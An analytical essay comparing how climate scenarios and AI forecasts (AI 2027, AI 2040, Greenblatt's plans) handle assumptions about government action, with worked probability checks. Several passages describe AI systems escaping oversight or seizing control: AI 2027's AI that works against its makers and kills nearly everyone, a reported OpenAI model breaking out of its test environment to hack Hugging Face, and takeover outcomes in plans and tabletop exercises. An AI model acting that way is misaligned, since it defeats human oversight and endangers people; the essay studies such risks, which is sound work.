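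Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, tried to measure how much each explanation contributes. RCP8.5 leads to about 4.5°C of warming by 2100, which is 1.7°C more than the 2.8°C in the provisional Medium scenario. To estimate warming without the progress of recent years, they used the average of the no-policy scenarios in the IPCC's latest database, about 3.5°C. With that baseline, policy and technology account for 0.7°C of the difference (3.5 − 2.8). The other 1.0°C is the difference between an extreme no-policy scenario and an average one, so it was never a real reduction in expected warming.

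The answer depends almost entirely on the 3.5°C. Skeptical Science's *Moving away from high-end emissions scenarios* (2025), also by Hausfather, puts the middle of the no-policy scenarios at about 4°C when researchers designed RCP8.5. The lowest of them had emissions close to RCP4.5, which is roughly where Medium is now. The same subtraction gives these results:

| Where the world was heading without policy | Due to policy and technology | Due to RCP8.5 being too high |
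|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C, as in RCP8.5 | 1.7°C | none |
| About 4°C, the middle of the range when RCP8.5 was designed | 1.2°C | 0.5°C |
| About 3.5°C, the average in the later database | 0.7°C | 1.0°C |
| About 2.8°C, close to the lowest no-policy scenarios | almost none | 1.7°C |

Only the third row is a published estimate, and it may be too low or too high. The IPCC published the database in 2022, so some of its no-policy scenarios already include part of the fall in clean energy costs since 2011. Hausfather and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the baseline slightly too low, which understates the progress. But if Pielke is right that the lower no-policy scenarios dropped out of the IPCC's collection around 2013, the average of the remaining scenarios might be too high.

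Forecasts made at the time are a useful check because nobody could adjust them with hindsight. Before the Paris climate agreement of 2015, the International Energy Agency expected 3.5°C of warming and Climate Action Tracker expected 3.6°C. Climate Action Tracker's estimate for existing policies has since fallen by about 1°C, which supports the view that the progress is real but well short of 1.7°C.

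The old worries were also more reasonable than they look in hindsight. Pielke co-wrote a 2008 paper that criticised no-policy scenarios as too optimistic because they relied on economies decarbonising spontaneously, an assumption it called "optimistic at best and unachievable at worst".

None of this separates the effect of climate policy from that of technology that would have improved anyway. Hausfather and colleagues use solar power to show how hard it would be to separate them. Bell Labs developed the early cells in the 1950s, the US energy department paid for research in the 1970s, and subsidies in Japan and Germany created a market in the 1990s and 2000s. Large Chinese investments then brought the price down much further. Governments were involved nearly throughout, but often for reasons other than the climate. Counting only climate policy would give less than 0.7°C from the same data,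 but nobody has a good estimate of how much less.

### What each of the newer scenarios answers

Researchers now mostly start from existing policy. The choice of scenario still depends on the question:

| Scenario | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No policy | What would have happened if governments had never acted? |
| Rollback (High) | What if governments undo what they have done? |
| Current policies (Medium, the IEA's Current Policies Scenario) | What if they keep existing policies and add nothing? |
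| Stated policies (the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario) | What if they also carry out their detailed plans? |
| Pledges (the IEA's Announced Pledges Scenario) | What if they keep every promise in full? |

The difference between two rows is often more useful than either row alone. For example, Climate Action Tracker's warming estimates for current policies and for pledges differ by 0.8°C.

The IEA retired its Current Policies Scenario after 2019 because the world was changing too quickly for it to be very useful, according to The Breakthrough Institute's *The New IEA Report Shows How We Are Flattening the Curve*. The agency introduced its pledges scenario in 2021, after countries responsible for over 66% of emissions had announced net-zero targets. It brought the Current Policies Scenario back in 2025.

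There is a decent case for both decisions. Existing policy is a poor guide to the future when governments add to it every year. But when the Stated Policies Scenario is the highest one available, readers can't see how much of the expected improvement depends on plans that governments might drop. That part is 0.4°C in the 2025 outlook. The change could also mislead people who follow only the top of the IEA's range, because they would have seen the outlook worsen by about that much in 2025 when the agency added a scenario.

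A current-policies forecast also depends on what the modeller assumes for the 70 years after about 2030, when many laws and targets end. Medium assumes that existing policies stay in place and that governments add no new ones. Skeptical Science's survey of published studies found a middle estimate of 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, with central estimates from 2.3°C to 3.0°C. Uncertainty about emissions and the climate's response widened the range to 1.9°C to 3.7°C. The final version of Medium gives 2.9°C, towards the upper end of the central estimates.

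So Medium could easily become the next "business as usual", despite the warning published with it. Hausfather expects governments to keep strengthening their policies, as they have for two decades, though they may also weaken them, as the United States has under Trump. Pielke suggests using the range between Medium and the next lower scenario, 2.3°C to 3.0°C, as the reference. This is closer to an all-things-considered forecast, because in the lower scenario governments tighten their policies after 2040. But the range doesn't allow for governments weakening their policies, so it relies partly on a political prediction.

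### What a no-policy scenario is still good for

A no-policy scenario is still the right comparison for measuring what climate policy has achieved in total. It has to share its assumptions about population, growth and other non-policy factors with the scenario it is compared to, and RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 didn't share theirs. It also gets harder to construct every year, as the world without climate policy moves further from anything researchers can observe.

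Climate scientists have also used RCP8.5 to study the effects of greenhouse gases. Its very high emissions produce strong warming in models, which makes those effects easier to distinguish from natural variation. This use doesn't require the emissions to be likely.

High warming is also possible without RCP8.5's emissions. Hausfather gives the Medium scenario about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C by 2100 and a 25% chance by 2150, because the climate may respond more strongly than expected. The carbon cycle may add to the warming. When models calculated carbon dioxide concentrations from RCP8.5's emissions, the results averaged 44 parts per million higher than the preset concentrations normally used for that scenario.

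Pielke goes too far in saying that the studies built on RCP8.5 have no practical value today. A study of what 4°C of warming does to crops is still informative if readers attach the result to the temperature rather than the date. The seriously flawed studies are those that presented the damage as what to expect by 2100, or that subtracted the damage under one pathway from the damage under another and called the difference the benefit of policy.

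A no-policy scenario is a bad baseline for judging a new policy. In Hausfather's runs, the Medium scenario reaches 2.9°C by 2100 and the Low scenario, in which governments cut emissions quickly, reaches 1.8°C. Moving from Medium to Low would avoid 1.1°C of warming. Compared with RCP8.5, which reaches 4.9°C in the same model, the Low scenario would appear to avoid 3.1°C. The extra 2°C is warming that past progress has already prevented or that was never likely, so a new policy can't prevent it.

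## What do AI forecasts assume about government action?

AI forecasters usually publish a date or a percentage and state their assumptions about government action only in a footnote, a chart caption or an interview. Those assumptions can differ between figures from the same team. Climate researchers, by contrast, now describe their scenarios by what governments do in them.

### Early forecasts with opposite assumptions

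In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast when somebody would build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then estimated when a developer could afford it. The median date was about 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040. The 2020 report did not try to model outside events that might halt AI research, so its date is a no-intervention forecast that does not already account for a deliberate halt.

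A commenter on the 2022 update thought the forecast might leave out the most important factor, regulation. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, a forecast of 2040 could be right about computing costs and still be 20 years too early. The commenter thought a long delay was plausible because governments tightly control nuclear power and human cloning, and because advanced chips come from very expensive factories that governments could easily monitor. Another reader replied that people probably wouldn't demand regulation until it was too late, and that governments would want the technology for themselves.

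The philosopher Toby Ord made the opposite choice in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human values. Both estimates allow for people responding as the risks grow, and Ord says that estimates based on business as usual would have been much higher. He compares the total risk to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which people will probably remove before pulling the trigger. This implies a total risk of about 1 in 3 without a response, though Ord gives no such figure for AI alone.

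A reader who thinks "1 in 10, but governments will surely do something" is therefore counting the response twice.

By 2023 the forecaster Matthew Barnett thought that most people worried about AI were making Cotra's choice without noticing. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) argues that many stories of AI catastrophe rest on an unstated assumption that society will overlook the danger or do little about it, which is close to what Schubert calls sleepwalk bias. Barnett expected substantial regulation by default, and cited President Biden's executive order on AI from that October. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it was weaker evidence of a lasting response than it seemed, but Barnett's argument didn't depend on it. He mainly argued that people would react more strongly as AI became more capable, which forecasters miss if they assume the reaction will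 stay at today's level.

### What governments do in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best-known AI forecast, and people often misread it as a forecast of what happens if governments do nothing. It tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, racing a Chinese rival called DeepCent. In the version where the race continues, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, in December 2027. The US government is busy throughout:

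| Date in the story | What the US government does |
|---|---|
| Late 2026 | The Defense Department expands its contracts with OpenBrain |
| February 2027 | The President decides against nationalising OpenBrain but adds security requirements, then authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent after China steals a model |
| May 2027 | OpenBrain's staff need security clearances |
| August 2027 | The White House tightens chip export controls, has OpenBrain employees wiretapped and plans for seizing rival companies' data centres |
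| October 2027 | Officials join company leaders on a committee that oversees OpenBrain |

In the forecast, the government takes many measures but hardly slows OpenBrain down until October. Most of the measures protect the lead over China, and the plan to seize data centres would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, that he and his co-authors tried to include whatever government involvement seemed most likely, though many of the smaller details were bound to be wrong. AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, says on its *About Us* page that major government intervention is unlikely before somebody builds an automated research engineer. After that, it expects major governments to "consider extreme moves". Lifland and his co-authors describe their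 goal as predictive accuracy, and they say in a footnote that they hope the story doesn't come true.

*AI 2027* is an attempt to predict what will happen, including how the government will respond. But it describes one path in detail and gives no overall probability of the outcome, so it isn't quite an all-things-considered forecast.

### Two endings

AI 2027 describes a scenario in which OpenBrain's researchers find signs in the autumn of 2027 that their most capable AI is working against them. The oversight committee must decide whether to continue, with its rival DeepCent only two months behind. If it continues, the AI designs a successor that serves the AI's own goals, spreads through government and industry, and kills nearly everyone in 2030. If it slows down, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, and its next systems share human goals.

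AI 2027 resembles a policy-conditional forecast in giving one outcome for each decision, but it doesn't use the same standard for both. The race ending follows what seemed most plausible at each step, while the slowdown ending follows what seemed most likely to leave humans in control. The slowdown ending therefore shows how a slowdown might succeed, but not how likely success would be. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write a version in which solving the problem took longer than two or three months, but couldn't find realistic geopolitics that would allow it. Even in the published version, OpenBrain can't be confident that its fix has worked.

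The difference between the two endings would therefore exaggerate the effect of slowing down. The authors also say that the slowdown ending isn't their recommendation, and they later set out their own proposals in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

### A path without surprises

A common objection to *AI 2027* is that its path is too smooth. Real life includes wars, scandals and sudden legislation, which can delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it up. Lifland largely accepts this and attributes the smoothness to choosing the most likely development at each step. If there is a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event, a writer who works this way will leave it out every month, even though the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thinks the scenario should perhaps have included more surprises, but that critics would have found any particular one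 far-fetched.

Each way a government might suddenly intervene is unlikely on its own, so a scenario built from likely steps tends to omit all of them, even if its authors think one of them will probably happen.

This helps explain why the year in the title of *AI 2027* was earlier than its authors' median estimates. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to start improving itself explosively. But *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. Other members of the team had later medians.

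### The model's date and the forecaster's date

The estimates behind the story rest on a different assumption about government. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their models extends the trend in how long a task AI can complete. The other estimates when AI will master a set of research tasks, then adds time for the skills those tasks don't test. The forecasters then adjusted the results for factors the models left out. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed its own estimates.

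| Median year for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-length model | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| Research-task model | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| "All-things-considered" forecast | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The second model assumes that growth in computing power halves starting in 2029 as investment runs short. But it also assumes "no government or self-imposed slowdown", so its dates are forecasts of what happens without intervention.

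The assumptions behind the last row are less clear. The adjustment covers influences such as geopolitics, which seem to include government delay, but the caption on the opening chart rules out a slowdown. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists government intervention among its reasons for a later date. The three figures in that row may therefore rest on different assumptions about government action, and part of the gap between 2028 and 2033 may come from those assumptions rather than from disagreement about AI.

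In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project clarified what its forecasts assume about government action. Its forecasters acknowledged that they hadn't thought much about the question, and that some of them had assumed no government slowdown even though their supporting documents implied the opposite. They decided that from then on all their forecasts would describe what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, which they think is more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. The project's "all-things-considered" dates now account for doubts about the model and shortages of training data, but not for policy.

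The project's 2026 model leaves out policy completely, as a simplified version shows. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can take over coding entirely. The uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

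Government action could lengthen this timeline in at least two ways. A six-month halt would extend it to 27 months. A cap on computing power that stretched the doubling time from five months to seven would extend it to about 30. The forecast includes neither, although the project has since added simulated training runs to its full model, partly to estimate the effects of such limits.

A reader who wants an all-things-considered forecast has to account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will take over coding by 2030 if nobody slows it down, and there is a 25% chance of a pause that would push the date past 2030. If the pause is equally likely however fast AI is advancing, the overall chance that AI will take over coding by 2030 is 0.60 × 0.75 = 45%.

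Governments are more likely to intervene when AI is advancing quickly, and this lowers the chance of early arrival. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 without a pause, and a 25% chance of being paused until after 2030. If the pause is equally likely however fast AI is advancing, the chance of arrival by 2030 is 0.60 × 0.75 = 45%. If the chance of a pause is instead 35% where AI would otherwise arrive by 2030 and 10% where it wouldn't, the average is still 25%, but the chance of arrival falls to 0.60 × 0.65 = 39%, because pauses are concentrated in the cases where they make a difference.

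### One essay, several assumptions

A single piece of writing can mix these assumptions about government action. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and adds in a footnote that this assumes no international pause on AI research. Alexander also gives a 50% chance that it will then take less than ten years for AI to do half of those jobs in practice. This second estimate does take government into account, since Alexander considers regulation the main reason it might take longer. Adding the two periods together therefore gives a date that assumes no international pause but allows for delays from regulation.

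Alexander put the chance of catastrophe at 20% before considering a pause realistic. In the essay, Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before it is too late to stop AI. If a pause removed the danger completely, the overall risk would fall to 0.6 × 20% = 12%. Alexander keeps it at 20%, partly because a pause may only postpone the danger and partly because pauses are more likely in worlds that are safer anyway. Alexander says the risk is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below 20% overall, and rounds both to 20%.

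The rounding hides a good deal. Say the two figures are 22% and 18%. If x is the risk in futures with a pause, then

0.18 = 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4 × x

so x is 12%. Futures with a pause would be ten points safer than futures without one, although the published number is the same whether or not it allows for a pause. Some of those ten points come from the kind of world in which countries agree to pause, so they don't measure what a pause would achieve.

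### What happened in 2026

Governments and companies did intervene in 2026, which gives these assumptions a first test. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

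OpenAI also paused some of its own work twice. Axios reported in August that the company was pausing some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covering training and evaluation of its most capable models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, was signed on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

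Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast assumed no government or self-imposed slowdowns, so OpenAI's two pauses strictly violate its condition. The forecast can still be scored in practice, because the pauses add up to only about 25 days at one company, and the first covered only part of its training. By comparison, Lifland's corrections to the two models in May 2025 moved their median dates by 18 and 15 months.

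The other measures probably mattered even less for this forecast. The forecast concerns what a company develops internally, and neither taking a model away from customers nor hiring auditors stops the company from training the next one. The AI Futures Project estimated in mid-2026 that AI had been advancing at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75%, AI progress would have fallen almost four months behind the scenario in 15 months, and nearly all of that gap must have opened before June.

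A forecast of when the public could use a new model would have been less accurate. The June order also shows that "no new policy" can be ambiguous, because the Commerce Department used powers it already had. A forecaster who assumed that Congress would pass no new AI law would have been right, but Anthropic's best models were still unavailable for 19 days.

The order counts against the AI Futures Project's view that major intervention was unlikely before AI could replace research engineers, since no company had reported such a system by June. A 19-day withdrawal may not count as major, but it is a stronger measure than the contracts with OpenBrain, which were the most the government had at that stage of the story. In the story, China also starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, and there is no sign of that.

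Governments can also push for fewer restrictions. FutureSearch reports that the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic remove safeguards from its models. In February 2026 the defence secretary labelled the company a "supply chain risk", but a federal judge blocked the designation. FutureSearch had predicted friction with government and found it "very real", but doubted that it would slow development much. In April it moved its forecast from 2032 to 2031.

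Barnett was right that governments would act, but forecasts that left government out have so far lost little accuracy as a result. That could change quickly, because a treaty limiting training would affect the outcomes these models predict far more than anything governments did in 2026.

### Did a forecast cause any of this?

There is good evidence that officials knew about *AI 2027*. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Congressional staffers have also played the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, in which participants act out the months after the first superhuman coder.

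There is no direct evidence that a forecast caused any of the measures of 2026. OpenAI's September pause followed a specific incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access. The June order came more than a year after Vance's interview, and no public document credits the order or the accord to a forecast. Some of the relevant evidence may be secret, since The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. Forecasts may have made officials and executives quicker to treat incidents like OpenAI's as alarming, but nobody has shown that they did.

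It is also unclear what Vance took from the story. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance didn't know, and worried that China would carry on if America stopped. Someone hoping for a pause might be encouraged that he considered the question. But his answer also fits an objection that the researcher Saffron Huang made soon after *AI 2027* came out. Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* quotes Huang calling the attempt to predict AI outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes", because it makes the predicted outcomes look inevitable. If readers conclude that a race with China is coming whatever they do, the forecast could help cause the race. Vance may well have held this view of China before he read the story, though, so his answer is weak evidence for Huang's worry.

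### How to tell which kind of forecast it is

The assumption about government is usually written down somewhere, but rarely next to the number:

| Forecast | What it assumes about government | Where to find this |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 timeline | Nothing halts AI research | In the body of the report |
| Ord's 1 in 10 | People respond about as much as Ord expects | In the discussion after the estimates |
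| The story in *AI 2027* | The government does what the authors thought most likely | In interviews and on the project's website |
| Lifland and Jurkovic's models | No slowdown | In a chart caption |
| AI Futures Project dates since mid-2026 | AI advances as fast as is technically feasible | In a clarification near the end of an update |
| Alexander's date of 2034 | No international pause | In a footnote |

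If the assumption isn't stated, one test is whether the forecaster would change the number if the United States and China agreed tomorrow to pause AI research for ten years. Someone giving an all-things-considered forecast would have to change it, while someone giving a no-intervention forecast could leave it alone, because the agreement would only mean that the forecast no longer described the real world. The AI Futures Project's use of the phrase "all things considered" shows that the phrase alone doesn't identify which kind of forecast is meant.

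What a timeline assumes about government action also depends on whether it forecasts what AI will be able to do or what people will use it for. Anthropic has predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets this as including AI that could automate perhaps a quarter or more of American remote white-collar work, if companies used it for that and regulation didn't prevent them. A law against replacing accountants with AI therefore wouldn't make the prediction wrong, but a ban on training larger models could.

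A risk estimate likewise depends on how much safety work the forecaster expects. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 assumes a serious effort on safety, so it would be too low for a world that made no such effort.

Sometimes readers can't find out whether a forecast already allows for government action. A reader who expects pauses as in the earlier example might see a forecast that gives a 60% chance of AI taking over coding by 2030. That reader's overall estimate would be 60% if the forecaster had already allowed for a pause, and about 39% if not.

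## How can AI risk be estimated separately for each policy?

Readers wouldn't have to guess whether a forecast allows for government action if the forecaster published its parts: the policies that governments might adopt, how likely each one is, and how likely a disaster would be under it. The calculation is the one used earlier for a single law, with more branches:

1. List the possible policies so that exactly one of them will apply. The list nearly always needs a final entry for everything else.
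2. Give each policy a probability. The probabilities must add up to 100%.
3. Estimate the risk of disaster under each policy.
4. Multiply each risk by the probability of its policy and add up the results.
5. Compare the total with an overall estimate that the forecaster made separately.

If the total and the overall estimate differ, at least one of the forecaster's numbers is wrong. This coherence check can expose a contradiction, but numbers that pass it can still be wrong.

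### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, applied this approach to the risk of misaligned takeover, in which AI with goals its makers didn't intend seizes control from humans. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, set out five plans, starting with the one that needs the most political will:

| Plan | Who acts on the risk |
|---|---|
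| A | Countries cooperate closely and spend about 10 years on a slow, controlled transition |
| B | The US government secures 1 to 3 years for safety work |
| C | The leading AI company spends its lead of 2 to 9 months on safety |
| D | A small team inside a company works on safety with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort |

The estimated risk of takeover runs from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. The overall risk is a weighted average of the risks under the five plans, so anyone who accepts these estimates must put it between 7% and 75%. Someone who forecasts 20% overall must be fairly optimistic about politics. If A and E were the only options, Plan A would need an 81% chance of happening for the average to be 20%.

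### AI 2040

Greenblatt later co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A* with five others. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published the scenario in July 2026. *AI 2040*, the post announcing it, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments.

The 2030 forecast assumes no intervention, but not all the authors share it. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare's podcast that 2030 was lead author Thomas Larsen's median and that he expected superintelligence sooner than Larsen did. The date is also approximate. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that in the scenario's version of an unrestrained race, AI takes over coding in early 2030 and reaches superintelligence in early 2031.

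Under Plan A, the United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Both countries declare where their AI chips are, admit each other's inspectors and pause all new training. Research restarts in 2030 on condition that developers publish nearly all of it. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, development pauses again until researchers know how to make more powerful systems safe.

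The table below compares this plan with several others. The risk of takeover and the chance of a great future are estimates by one author, Eli Lifland, who assumed that governments or companies attempt each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of estimates from five authors.

| Plan | Risk of misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that this plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
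| A: verified slowdown agreed with China | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme and use the extra time for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down by at least two months through domestic regulation | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company slows down by at least a month on its own | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

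Another option, Plan S, is to shut down frontier development indefinitely. The authors think it might be better than Plan A but expect the agreement behind it to collapse within about a decade. Lifland's table doesn't include Plan S, and the authors count its probability under "Other".

All five authors who gave probabilities consider Plan D the most likely. For Plan A, Hamamoto cites a 3–15% chance from the scenario's own comparison of the plans, while 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, gives 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". The podcast's range is probably higher partly because more possible agreements would fit that looser description.

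At least one author's estimates also changed soon after publication. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare in early August, said Kokotajlo had since raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%, and Kokotajlo didn't dispute this.

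According to the summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo also puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A. This is lower than any of the authors' estimates of takeover under that plan, which range from 19% to 30%. The difference may be because a takeover could fall short of total catastrophe, or because Kokotajlo is assuming that governments carry out the plan well.

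### Which outcome counts

The choice of policy can depend on which of Lifland's two outcome columns is used. Lifland gives Plan B, which sabotages China, a lower risk of takeover than C+, which regulates American companies, so someone who cared only about takeover would prefer Plan B. But both plans have a 25% chance of a great future. Sabotage allows more time for safety work, but according to Hamamoto, the authors also think it carries a high risk of war.

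The benefit of Plan A also depends on which outcome is measured. Compared with Plan D, it lowers the risk of takeover by 47 percentage points but raises the chance of a great future by only 32 points. If a great future rules out takeover, 30% of Plan A futures avoid takeover but are still less than great, perhaps because a few people control the AI. A table of "AI risk" under each policy should therefore include a definition of the outcome being estimated.

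### Do the parts add up?

Each person's probabilities have to be checked for coherence separately. The ranges in the last column can't be used directly because they combine figures from different people, so the lowest figures add up to 54% and the highest to 125%.

Suppose someone accepts Lifland's risks and gives Plan A a 10% chance, B 10%, C+ 20%, C 15% and D 25%. All of these are within the authors' ranges, and the last is Lifland's own figure. They add up to 80%, and the risk they contribute is

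0.10 × 28 + 0.10 × 50 + 0.20 × 55 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.25 × 75 ≈ 47%

The remaining 20% is in "Other". The overall risk would be 47% if none of the futures in that category led to takeover, and 67% if all of them did. The category includes both a complete shutdown and futures with almost no safety work, so a single average for it would be little more than a guess. A forecaster who leaves this much in "Other" should at least split it into better and worse futures.

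Kokotajlo's estimates allow a rough test against a real overall forecast, since he has said in an interview that there is a 70% chance of things going "horribly wrong". His risk of takeover is 90% under Plan D and about 70% under Plan C. The calculation below uses 25% for Plan A, about the middle of the authors' range, and applies his Plan C figure to everything else:

| Plan | Chance that it happens | Risk of takeover | Contribution to overall risk |
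|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 25% | 4 points |
| D | 30% | 90% | 27 points |
| Everything else | 55% | 70% | 38 points |
| Total | 100% | | 69% |

The total is almost exactly 70%, so his numbers seem consistent. The match is only suggestive, because "horribly wrong" may include disasters other than takeover. Hamamoto notes that the phrase doesn't mean the same as extinction.

By the same table, Kokotajlo's change of mind in August should have lowered the total from 69% to 66%, with Plan A at 18%, Plan D at 20% and everything else at 62%. But the incident that made governments more likely to act was also evidence that AI is harder to control. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it was a more egregious case of misalignment than he had expected by that time. If it raised the risk under every plan by about three points, the overall forecast would stay at 69%. Anyone who saw only that number would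 miss that he had become more hopeful about governments and less hopeful about AI.

### Where two forecasters disagree

Splitting the forecast also shows what people disagree about. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo give Plan D nearly the same chance of happening, 28% and 30%, but they disagree about how dangerous such a race would be. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover under that plan at 45%, and Kokotajlo puts it at 90%.

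This affects how much they should be willing to give up for a deal with China. All the authors put the risk under Plan A at between 19% and 30%, so moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by at least 60 percentage points on Kokotajlo's estimates and by at most 26 on Greenblatt's. Both can recommend Plan A, but a critic who showed that the deal would require large sacrifices might change Greenblatt's mind more easily than Kokotajlo's.

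In the scenario's chapter on Plan C, a slowdown of a few months, Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at about 20%. This is puzzling because 20% is also the bottom of the scenario's range for Plan A, an international agreement with years of safety work. By this measure, Plan A would be hardly any safer than Plan C.

The most likely explanation is that the two estimates are conditional on different things. Lifland's estimates differ in the same way, at about 50% in the chapter on Plan C but 55% and 60% for the plan's two versions in the comparison table. The chapter describes one particular scenario, while the table covers good and bad ways of carrying out each plan. Subtracting a figure in one from a figure in the other would misstate the effect of policy, as happened when climate researchers subtracted RCP4.5 from RCP8.5.

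### Making a plan safer or making it likelier

Greenblatt concluded in 2025 that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, even though Plan A had by far the lowest risk. This can make sense because reducing the risk under a plan lowers the overall risk in proportion to the chance of that plan. Lifland later gave Plan D a 25% chance and Plan A a 10% chance. With those numbers, reducing the risk under Plan D by 10 points lowers the overall risk by 2.5 points, compared with 1 point for the same reduction under Plan A.

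People can also try to make a safer plan more likely. Each percentage point of probability that moves from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.47 points, so moving five lowers it by about 2.4. On these figures, making a race 10 points safer lowers the overall risk about as much as making the treaty five points likelier. The table doesn't show which is easier, so an engineer at an AI company and a diplomat could agree on every number in it and still sensibly work on different plans.

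### Scenario scrutiny

The risk under Plan A depends on how an agreement without close precedent would work in practice. The AI Futures Project tried to work this out through what it calls scenario scrutiny, which involves writing a detailed story in which the plan succeeds and looking for points where it would fail. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI fail when examined this way.

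If the Plan A deal collapsed, a new race would start with far more computing power, because companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about ten times as fast. At that speed, a step to superintelligence that would have taken a year before the deal might take five or six weeks. The plan therefore requires that either country can destroy the data centres built under the agreement, either with kill switches or because the data centres are located where the rival could easily seize them. A one-page proposal for a slowdown could easily have missed this risk.

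A common criticism is that the scenario assumes away the political obstacles. Kokotajlo acknowledged this to Lawfare, saying that the story "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably.

A forecast of what a plan would do can reasonably assume that a government adopts it, because the chance of adoption can be estimated separately. But the forecast shouldn't also assume that the government behaves unusually well afterwards. Alexander describes an America that "makes only good choices", which signing a treaty can't guarantee. A real government might sign and then appoint incompetent regulators. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plan A would most likely fail because regulators approved a dangerous AI that they wrongly believed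 to be safe. Lifland's 28% seems to allow for such failures, since it is a median across different ways of carrying out the plan, so it is a better guide to the risk than the story.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement also objected that the scenario doesn't consider that a government alarmed by AI might take over the AI companies by 2028. This is only partly right, because Plan B merges the main American laboratories into one project under the president. But no plan combines a government takeover with a deal with China, or includes a takeover for domestic reasons alone. If either is likely, the list of policies is incomplete, and the missing policy's probability is included in "Other" rather than estimated separately.

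### Playing the plans out

The project also tests its plans in tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team has run about 100, most of which start a few months before AI can automate AI research. These usually end with AI systems that could easily take over if they were misaligned. About ten exercises began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A, and they went much better on average.

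Some of them ended badly. In about two of these, governments restricted computing power but did not make research public, and safety work advanced slowly. A new administration then removed the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over. In another, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator.

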